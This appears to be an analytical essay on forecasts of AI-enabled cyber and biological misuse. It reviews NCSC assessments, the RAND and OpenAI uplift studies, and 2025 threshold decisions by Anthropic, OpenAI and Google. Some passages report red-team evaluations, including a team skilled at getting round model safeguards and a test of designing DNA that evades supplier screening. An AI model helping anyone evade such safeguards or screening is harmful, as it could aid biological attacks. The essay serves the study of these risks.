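| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
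| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Getting data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

From lowest to highest, the grades are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant, so "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". The NCSC did not quantify any of them, and one entry gives a probability instead of a size. These are analysts' judgements, not uplift measured in trials.

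Novices have the largest single gain in the table, in phishing, though they start from a low base. Much of the apparent reversal from the NCSC's view in March 2023 may be due to a difference in the tasks considered. David C and Paul J had played down a fear that was partly about chatbots teaching people to design ransomware, whereas in 2024 the NCSC expected novices to gain most in getting access and gathering information.

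The assessment is less clear about malware. Its table gives novices a moderate gain in attack tools, but its text predicts that any gain in developing malware will "highly likely be restricted" to attackers who are already capable. The table may refer to simple tools and the text to advanced ones. Without that distinction, someone who found novices writing working malware with AI in 2025 could call the assessment either right or wrong.

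The NCSC judged that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It mentioned advanced malware as one example but did not say what else would count. It considered highly capable states best placed to develop these uses first, because they required expertise, equipment, time, money and good training data. It saw a "realistic possibility" that these requirements would matter less as better models spread.

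The whole forecast assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC warned that a breakthrough could have serious consequences for malware and for attacks on *zero-days*, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Stating the assumption was sensible, but the NCSC did not define a significant breakthrough. If models had begun finding zero-days in large numbers in 2025, it could have said either that its forecast was wrong or that the forecast no longer applied.

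The NCSC still deserves some credit for its caution about advanced uses, because it said "not yet" in advance and gave an approximate date. If no such uses appeared in 2024, that was the outcome it thought most likely, and it needs no explanation after the fact. But "unlikely" on the yardstick left a 25% to 35% chance that they would appear within about 11 months, so their absence would be only modest evidence of good judgement.

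### Five claims in one warning

These warnings combine at least five claims. "AI will make cyberattacks worse" could be true because of better phishing alone, even if AI never found an unknown flaw. A *baseline* is the starting situation against which to judge a change, and a *measure* is what someone would count to detect it.

| Claim | Date | Baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better phishing | Already happening, and growing to January 2026 (NCSC) | In words only: messages with telltale mistakes | None |
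| Easier entry for novices | Already happening (Check Point Research); to 2025 (UK government); to January 2026 (NCSC) | In words only: attacks that were beyond novices before | None, only verbal grades |
| More and worse ransomware | To 2025 (UK government); to January 2026 (NCSC) | None | None |
| Automated intrusion | Unlikely by 2025 (UK government); likely by December 2027 (Aksela and colleagues) | Implied: people run the attacks | None, though "fully" sets a standard |
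| Discovery of unknown flaws | Possibly covered by the forecast for December 2027 (Aksela and colleagues); otherwise none | Implied: people find the flaws | None, though flaws are countable |

The NCSC wrote that by 2025 everyone would find it difficult to tell whether an email was genuine, however much they knew about security. This claim about phishing was close to testable, since researchers could show people real and fake emails in 2023 and again in 2025 and compare their scores. But the NCSC did not name such a test or say how low the scores would have to go. Counting AI-written phishing emails would not have been easy either, since Europol had found in 2023 that tools for detecting AI-written text were very inaccurate.

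Testing the claim about novices requires an uplift trial like those for biology, and none of these warnings cited one. A rise in the number of attackers would be weaker evidence, because novices can also buy ready-made tools from other criminals.

Ransomware is easier to count, but the NCSC hedged its claim about ransomware most. Criminals often use phishing to get into a network before they lock its files, so better phishing should lead to more ransomware. The assessment concluded that novices' improved access would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat, which on the yardstick means a 55% to 75% chance. AI could contribute even in a year when total ransomware fell. In a press release the same day, the NCSC dropped the word "likely" and used the headline to describe ransomware as a threat "expected to rise with AI".

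Automated intrusion is the clearest of the five. If software breaks into a network and completes the attack without a person directing it, hacking has been automated in at least that case. It is harder to decide how much human help an attack can involve and still count as automated. An attacker who picks the target and approves each step has automated less than one who types a single instruction and leaves.

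The last claim is easy to confuse with a more modest one. The NCSC noted that attackers were already taking less time to exploit flaws after a software maker published a fix, and thought AI was highly likely to shorten that time further. Finding a flaw that nobody has reported takes a different skill from exploiting a public one, and the NCSC expected vulnerability research to keep relying on human experts in the near term. CIR Magazine's summary of the Finnish forecast refers to AI that finds "vulnerabilities", which might mean either public or unreported flaws.

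### Why "volume and impact will rise" is hard to fail

Suppose a country records 100 serious cyberattacks in the year before the NCSC's forecast and 110 two years later. The rise would fit the forecast, but AI need not have caused any of it. If attacks were already growing by 5% a year because more businesses had moved online, there would have been about 110 anyway.

Now suppose the number falls to 90. The forecast could still be right, because without AI there might have been only 80. The NCSC also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat, so attacks could fall even if AI helped attackers a great deal, provided it helped defenders more. The total number of attacks is not enough to establish whether either explanation is true. To make the forecast testable, the NCSC would have had to estimate how many attacks to expect without AI, or count only those in which investigators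 could establish that AI had helped. "Impact" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to money, stolen records or days of disruption, which need not rise together.

Near the end of the assessment, the NCSC wrote that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers have used AI effectively. By that standard, a wave of attacks by a gang that had never used AI would count in favour of the forecast.

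Before the two years were up, the NCSC had begun to say that what it forecast was already happening. Its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* reported, in almost the same words as the original prediction, that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks", and then referred to the January assessment. The NCSC has since published another assessment, covering the period to 2027.

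The forecast was probably true, and it gave organisations a good reason to improve their defences. But the NCSC's 95% confidence is less impressive because so few outcomes could have counted against the forecast. Its claim that novices would gain nothing from AI in moving through a network was riskier, because a single good trial could have refuted it.

### The contrast with biology

Cyberattacks are common every year, so it is hard to tell how many would have happened without AI. The worst biological warnings concerned a single rare event, such as a pandemic started with an engineered virus. People would notice that pandemic without a baseline for comparison, although investigators might struggle to prove where the virus came from. Years without such an attack are weak evidence against the warnings, because one is unlikely in any given year.

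Amodei forecast a capability, whereas the NCSC mainly forecast attacks and the damage they would do. Even a perfect test of a model's hacking skill would not show whether the NCSC's forecast was right, because attackers might not use the model or defenders might stop them.

The not-yet explanation is weak for phishing. In early 2024 the NCSC said that criminals were already using AI for phishing, so if phishing did not get worse over the next two years, unready models would be an unlikely reason. The explanation fits automated intrusion and the discovery of unknown flaws much better, because forecasters expected the important capabilities for those to come later. Evaluators can check whether these capabilities have arrived by giving successive models the same network to break into or the same software to search.

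## The null results of 2024 and the charge of crying wolf

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI published the first two studies to compare people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Neither found that the chatbot gave a statistically significant advantage in preparing a biological attack. Both studies tested models from the summer of 2023, whereas Amodei's warning was about the models of 2025 and 2026. Sceptics nevertheless took the results as a sign that the warnings of 2023 had been wrong, and by the end of the year a *New York Times* columnist had described a "crying wolf problem" among people who worry about AI safety.

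### RAND's attack planners

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 45 people to play would-be attackers. Teams of three each worked on one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack but did no laboratory work. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

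The main comparison had twelve teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B" (RAND did not name the models). Four biology experts scored each plan's biology and four security experts scored its operations, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with a 4 and a 9 got 6. This slightly penalises lopsided plans, because an attack needs both parts to work.

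| Group | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either chatbot | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

If chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur 64% of the time (p = 0.64), so luck could easily explain the gap. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

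Twelve teams is a small sample. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about 1 point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The study is good evidence that these chatbots did not greatly improve the plans, but it could have missed a modest improvement.

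The chatbots' safeguards also complicate the result, because a low score could mean either that a model could not produce the answer or that its safeguards blocked it. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its facts, which slowed them down. Mouton and colleagues tested only models with guardrails, whereas Amodei's forecast was about models without them.

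Nor did the main comparison test the fear that chatbots would empower beginners, because RAND had tried to give every team someone with experience in biology. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots did badly even with a chatbot, scoring 2.12 and 1.25. But no team of beginners worked with the internet alone, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots had helped them. Another extra team, of people skilled at getting round safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan of all. Its chat logs suggested that it owed this to careful reading of the scientific literature and not to the chatbot. (Its score of 5.24 may also be generous, since only four experts marked the plan and it skipped the group discussion that lowered the other scores.)

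### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each worked alone on five research tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

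GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41, though this may only be because chatbots write longer answers. It did not save time. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive.

Critics disputed the statistics. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false positive even if there are no real effects. OpenAI ran many tests, so it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, each with a threshold of 0.1%. None of the differences was significant after the correction, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only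 that measure. Walsh (2024) reported that this was the critics' main objection.

The statistical correction guards against researchers picking the one test that gives a striking result after they have seen the data, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI wanted the study to serve as a "tripwire" that would warn of danger, and it noted that for this purpose a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. GPT-4 without safeguards probably helped experts a little with research, but the study was too small to be sure.

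Participants in OpenAI's study also had only one session of up to five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or analyse data. Anyone who missed an early step in a procedure got no credit for the later ones, so, as Walsh pointed out, a person who made one early mistake could score much the same as someone who knew nothing. The study tested whether people could find information and did not ask them to make anything.

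### How the results became a verdict

News coverage left out some of these limits. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said in its headline that the model was "no more risky than online search", although OpenAI had found higher average scores with GPT-4 and could not tell whether they were due to chance. RAND's press release did limit the claim to current AI in its title, which DailyAI gives as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". Walsh still thought RAND might have overstated its result, because the teams had only written plans.

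In April the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used both studies to argue that the warnings had been a mistake. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* describes an "about-face" by scientists and technology companies. It says experts told policymakers that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", then looked more closely and found that chatbots added no significant new capability. ITIF thought that proposals such as a ban on open-source models would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer, and preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

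ITIF had a strong case against people who had said the danger already existed. Alstott, of RAND, told the Senate in September 2023 that existing models could assist attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, his colleagues found that models gave no meaningful help even with planning such an attack.

The evidence that experts had changed their minds is weaker. According to ITIF, RAND's 2024 report "essentially reverses the tone" of its report from the year before. That earlier report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), found that AI could produce concerning text but left AI's effect on real operations to future research. The 2024 study answered that open question rather than reversing an earlier answer, though its result was more reassuring than the first report had sounded.

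ITIF also treated statements about the present as if they covered the future. It quoted RAND's finding about the "current generation" of models. It also quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body Congress had set up, but left out the words "At this time" from the start of the commission's sentence. ITIF correctly summarised Amodei's warning as a claim about what could happen in "the next few years" without additional guardrails, but answered it with tests of models from the previous summer.

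### Laboratory skill and the rest of the chain

A better argument that the warnings were wrong did not depend on how good the models of 2023 were. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In November 2023 she told Semafor that each step in making such a weapon takes different, highly trained people. Much of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. It matters especially in biology because the material is fragile, and even the acidity of water can kill a microbe. She thought AI might one day replace some of these experts' work but could not replace their laboratory experience.

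If she is right, a chatbot could supply everything in the literature and still leave a beginner unable to make a weapon, so better models would not bring the danger any closer. OpenAI's study partly supported her view. Its participants found step-by-step methods for dangerous work online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare. OpenAI concluded that the obstacle was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology.

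Rocco Casagrande, the former weapons inspector who had taken test tubes to the White House, disagreed. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had tested Claude for Anthropic, and he told Semafor that models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. He also co-wrote OpenAI's study, so at least one person who reported a null result was publicly worried about the danger.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, directly challenged the argument about tacit knowledge. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argued that language models can put into words what such a project needs. Three models from 2024 gave them what they judged to be accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide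 a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The bomber is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can learn difficult technical work alone, but a weaker one to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which rests on how easily living material dies. The conversations show what the models could explain, but not whether a beginner could follow the explanation in a laboratory. Only laboratory trials could show that, and researchers did not report large ones until later.

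In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the fullest sceptical review of the period. They examined the published evidence for two routes to harm: chatbots that supply information and specialised tools that help design pathogens. They found four studies of chatbots. The MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group without a chatbot. The RAND and OpenAI studies had one and found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail to judge whether it was significant. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies, so the evidence was less independent than it looked.

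Peppin and colleagues' main criticism was that all four studies examined only the information stage. An attacker must also turn a design into a living agent, grow and test it, and spread it. They knew of no study that had measured whether help with the first stage made success at the later ones more likely. They recommended what they called whole-chain analysis, which would follow the risk through every stage, including access to materials and laboratories.

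This objection applies to many of the 2023 warnings, which moved quickly from what a chatbot could explain to what its user could do. It shows only that nobody had demonstrated a link between the two, not that none exists. Peppin and colleagues wrote that their findings did not support conclusions about future models, and that biological harm from AI remained "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". That phrase is close to saying "not yet", although people often cite the paper alongside ITIF's article as evidence that the alarm was false.

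They were bolder about design tools, predicting that progress would be irregular and slower than elsewhere in AI because the biological data needed to train such tools is expensive to produce and often private. Like many of the warnings, this forecast gives no date or measure by which anyone could show it to be wrong.

### What a null result rules out

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail within three years because a cavity beneath it is growing. If an inspector drills in the first year and finds the cavity too small to matter, he has refuted anyone who said the dam was about to fail, but not the engineer. To refute the engineer, he would have to drill again later and find that the cavity had not grown.

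The studies of January 2024 were the first tests. Amodei had told the Senate that the models of 2023 supplied the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably", and RAND's teams made much the same complaint about the models they used. The null results therefore agreed with the most prominent warning about what the technology could do in 2023. They could not test the part of that warning about July 2025 to July 2026, because neither study included an older or newer generation of models to show a trend.

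Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far attack planning lay beyond the models' abilities. It might be "just beyond" them, so that the next generation would manage it, or so complex that language models would never manage it. They called it "an open question" whether their finding would last. By June 2025, OpenAI, one of the two organisations behind the null results, was warning about its next models (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*).

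The same reply is valid only for a limited time. It was fair to tell ITIF in April 2024 that the period covered by Amodei's forecast had not started, but a null result from unguarded models in July 2026 would have directly tested that forecast. The reply also doesn't answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted that more knowledge would ever be enough. Answering her requires evidence from people doing laboratory work.

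### Anthropic checks its own warning

Anthropic returned to its forecast in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, 15 months after Amodei's testimony. The company said that "about a year ago" it had warned of real risks within two to three years, and that "we are now substantially closer to such risks". It urged governments to act within 18 months.

Developers seldom revisit their old warnings in public, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so and for not quietly restarting the two-to-three-year timeline. A company that wanted only to frighten legislators would not have admitted, as Anthropic did, that it did not know exactly when the dangers would arrive and that the uplift from a leading model, compared with existing software and the internet, was "still relatively small".

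Anthropic's post was a weak measure of progress, though. Its figures came from two general tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to human experts' 81.2%. The post also quoted the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, which had found that some models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs.

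These large gains were relevant because RAND's teams had lost time checking a chatbot's facts, and a model that makes fewer scientific mistakes would waste less of their time. But a science quiz does not test whether a model can supply the missing steps Amodei had described, let alone whether a person could carry them out. On those questions, Anthropic said only that its own testers had found "continued progress" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

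Anthropic's description of the uplift hardly changed between July 2023 and October 2024. It first called the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and later said the uplift was still relatively small and "growing rapidly", without giving a figure. Both statements may have been true, since something can double several times and remain small. But without numbers, readers could not tell whether the risk was growing as predicted or had barely changed.

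"Substantially closer" is also ambiguous. By October 2024 between 40% and 60% of the stated horizon had passed, so Anthropic was closer to its forecast date regardless of what the models could do. A useful check would have shown whether progress was ahead of or behind the forecast. The 2024 post also used a standard that is much easier to meet. It referred to models that "might pose real risks", whereas in 2023 Amodei spoke of models that could "fill in all the missing pieces". Counting from "about a year ago" instead of from the July hearing would also make the deadline about three months later.

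So this was an honest update on what Anthropic believed, but it gave no one else a way to check that belief. Anthropic could have provided one by running the same uplift test on its 2023 and 2024 models and publishing both results, without revealing the dangerous questions.

### Who cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist, moderated a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said there that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". He was talking about catastrophe from AI in general, not only from misuse.

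The remark could mean that advocates had made false predictions, or only that the public had stopped listening. People could have stopped listening even if no prediction had been false, if they remembered a vague sense of alarm and not what anyone predicted. Headlines that turned Amodei's conditional forecast into talk of imminent attacks would have left them with that sense of alarm.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' concern about AI, tested the first claim. She looked at several published accusations of crying wolf, including Roose's, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. Some critics had treated a call for regulation as a prediction of disaster. She then asked on Twitter for specific predictions about AI catastrophe that had proved false.

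Nobody sent an example that met her standard, though she did find mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed strict controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and developers had already released models above that line. Critics also accused StopAI, a protest group, of claiming that models of about that size risked human extinction and then deleting the claim. She could not verify the accusation but found it believable. Others complained about OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019. She attributed the delay to worries about misinformation and other minor misuse.

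She acknowledged that fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, that her followers mostly agreed with her, and that her standard was high. A larger problem is that few predictions could have failed by the time she searched. She noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, could not be proved wrong before 2043. Amodei's forecast of two to three years could not begin to count for at least another six months, and warnings without dates could not appear on her list at all. The absence of failed predictions may mean that forecasters were accurate, or only that they had made few predictions that could fail.

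She might have had more luck if her search had been aimed at misuse. The boy in the fable shouts that the wolf is there when it is not, so the charge of crying wolf fits false claims about what the best current models can do. Alstott's claim about existing models comes close, at least if he meant that they gave decisive help. Amodei had said that the danger might arrive in two or three years if nobody put safeguards in place.

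Hastings-Woodhouse advised advocates to stress their uncertainty and to present their policies as protection against a possible disaster, not a certain one. She suggested more tentatively that they spend less effort on forecasting and more on planning for powerful AI to arrive soon. She reasoned that making fewer and vaguer forecasts would leave them less open to accusations of crying wolf, and that the right preparations would hardly differ whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2028.

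She is right that people often don't need an exact date to act, as with Matheny's advice to invest in biosecurity. But timing matters more when a measure is expensive or restrictive. A government considering a ban on open models has good reason to ask whether the danger is two years away or twenty, and someone who declines to estimate gives it little help.

Vaguer forecasts would also make the accusations harder to answer. In 2024 Amodei's defenders could reply to ITIF by pointing to his dates. If he had said only that AI would one day help people make bioweapons, nobody could have told whether his forecast had failed or was not yet due. Listeners would also have less reason to trust advocates in general, since people who exaggerate can avoid failed predictions by being vague too.

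Her advice to stress uncertainty doesn't have this drawback, because a forecast can give a modest probability and still set a specific date. "A 30% chance by July 2026" conveys more doubt than "soon", and people can still check in July 2026 whether it happened.

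## Developers judge models close to biological thresholds in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model that it treated as past its threshold for biological weapons, and in July OpenAI did the same. Neither company said it had shown that its model was past the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. Amodei had forecast that models would have dangerous capabilities in a period beginning on 25 July 2025. Both releases came within about two months of that date, but they do not establish that the models had the capabilities he forecast.

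In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that rapid progress on tests of dangerous knowledge was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models".

### From "on the cusp" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI first judged a model's biological risk that year when it assessed deep research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, describes the tool's tests and risks. OpenAI rated the biological risk as medium because the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A model would be rated high risk if it could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI wrote that several of its tests put its models "on the cusp" of doing so, and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future".

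Anthropic gave a similar account on 19 March in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), saying that its models fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them a substantially greater risk to national security. In one small study, novices who used Claude wrote better plans for acquiring a bioweapon than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, but thought they were "getting closer" to the threshold for its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

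In April OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. The company wrote that even its most advanced models, with their safeguards removed, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI could test its own models without safeguards, and its statement supports half of the not-yet explanation, that the dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

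Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic measures the help against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so the threshold does not become harder to reach as chatbots improve.

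Anthropic uses *rule-out* tests, which can show that a model is safely below a threshold, and *rule-in* tests, which can show that it has crossed one. A rule-out test sets an easy task, because a model that fails it will not manage the dangerous one. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold is much harder and usually requires a trial with people. For Opus 4, Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests, and the model did too well on them for the company to rule out the danger. A good score on a rule-out test does not show that the danger is present, because a model that manages the easy task may still fail the dangerous one.

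Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. Its policy still requires them unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also acknowledged the uncertainty in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 also depended on how ready the safeguards were. The company had thought it might need ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but decided against it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then prepared the safeguards for stronger models. Launching Opus 4 with them let the company practise before it was certain they were necessary. If the safeguards had taken another three months to build, Anthropic might have released the same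 model and activated ASL-3 later.

On 18 June OpenAI said it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its high threshold. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines this as providing "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, was still below that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a bioweapon.

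The notice proved correct 29 days later, on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. The agent can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the threshold as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

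OpenAI's reason was that small improvements add up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold and each new one was a little better, so at some point the company had to decide that the next small improvement was enough to cross it. This is sensible, but it means that capabilities need not have jumped between o3 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI could have made the same decision one model earlier or later on much the same evidence.

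Google reported a similar result in August, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons. Under Google's safety framework, models should reach this level before they reach the threshold above it, which concerns help that would let people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google did not claim that Deep Think had crossed that threshold.

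### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most widely reported evidence that year was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures practical laboratory knowledge of viruses. Researchers from the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published it in April. They wanted to know whether models had the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had said AI could not replace.

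Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* describes a typical question, in which someone has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and something has gone wrong. The model has to identify the most likely problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full set has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

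Each question presents several statements, and the model has to select every true one and no false ones. If there are five statements, there are 31 ways to select at least one, so someone who guesses will nearly always be wrong. Virologists answered questions in their own specialisms and still averaged only 22.1%. Chow reports these scores:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists with PhDs | 22.1% |
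| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |

These scores are good evidence that models were improving at a relevant skill. The models and the virologists answered the same kind of question, the models came from three companies, and the questions were about fixing failed experiments rather than reciting facts. In March, Anthropic had reported that Claude went from below the virologists' score to comfortably above it within a year.

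The test is much less useful for establishing when models became dangerous. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the virologists almost a year before Anthropic treated any model as past its threshold. OpenAI used a different set of 350 SecureBio questions, each with only one right answer, and people averaged 40%. Every model OpenAI tested scored higher, including GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If the ability to answer these questions as well as an expert were all that a would-be attacker lacked, the dangerous capability would date from 2024, and the 2025 warnings would have been late.

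By May 2025 Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) saturated, meaning that models already scored too well for it to be useful as a warning. The test could no longer show that a model was below the threshold for dangerous capability, and it had not been designed to show that a model was above it. A virologist who answers a written question correctly also has experience doing the experiment, which a beginner with a chatbot lacks.

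### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic needed a more direct test of the threshold, so it ran an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would have to take.

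The internet group scored an average of 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the internet group's score, which gave an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

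The upper limit was also out of reach. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since the largest possible gain over 25% is 75 points. It could have been reached only if it means a score of 80%. When a limit is set as a multiple, the result depends heavily on the comparison group's score, and this group was small.

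The results were uncertain. Anthropic reported averages of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, each plus or minus 13 points. At the ends of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. Both extremes are unlikely, but a result of 2.53 from such small groups does not rule out a real figure of 2.8 or more. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious about the result, though it was nominally acceptable.

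The other tests disagreed with each other:

| Test | Result that would have raised concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 (below 0.50 would rule out the danger) | 0.83, on the best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.72 |
| Questions about bioweapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 |
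| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | A usable design that also evades several screening methods | Usable designs or evasion, but never both |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level at which Anthropic would rule the danger in, but it did not improve on its predecessor on the bioweapons questions. Anthropic thought the grading of those questions was unreliable. Deloitte's specialists, who spent three days questioning the models, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also found that it made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

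Unlike Anthropic's October 2024 update, the trial provided a comparison of successive models on the same scale. Deloitte re-marked the earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7 with its new list and found an uplift of 1.53 times. The not-yet explanation predicts this kind of increase, from 1.53 to 2.53 in one generation. But both models date from 2025, so the comparison does not show how much the models of 2023 could have helped people.

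These trials all involved writing plans. Anthropic called them "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, gave some evidence about laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic had asked eight people to carry out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no visible advantage, and everyone did surprisingly well.

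Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts think. That would weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but it would also weaken the case that a chatbot would help much, because people with only the internet did well too. Eight people doing easy procedures are not enough to settle either point.

### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent using question sets and experts who tried the model, but ran no comparable trial of the agent's full abilities. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist, who scored 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, all the models scored above 63%, a level only the top fifth of PhD experts reach, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

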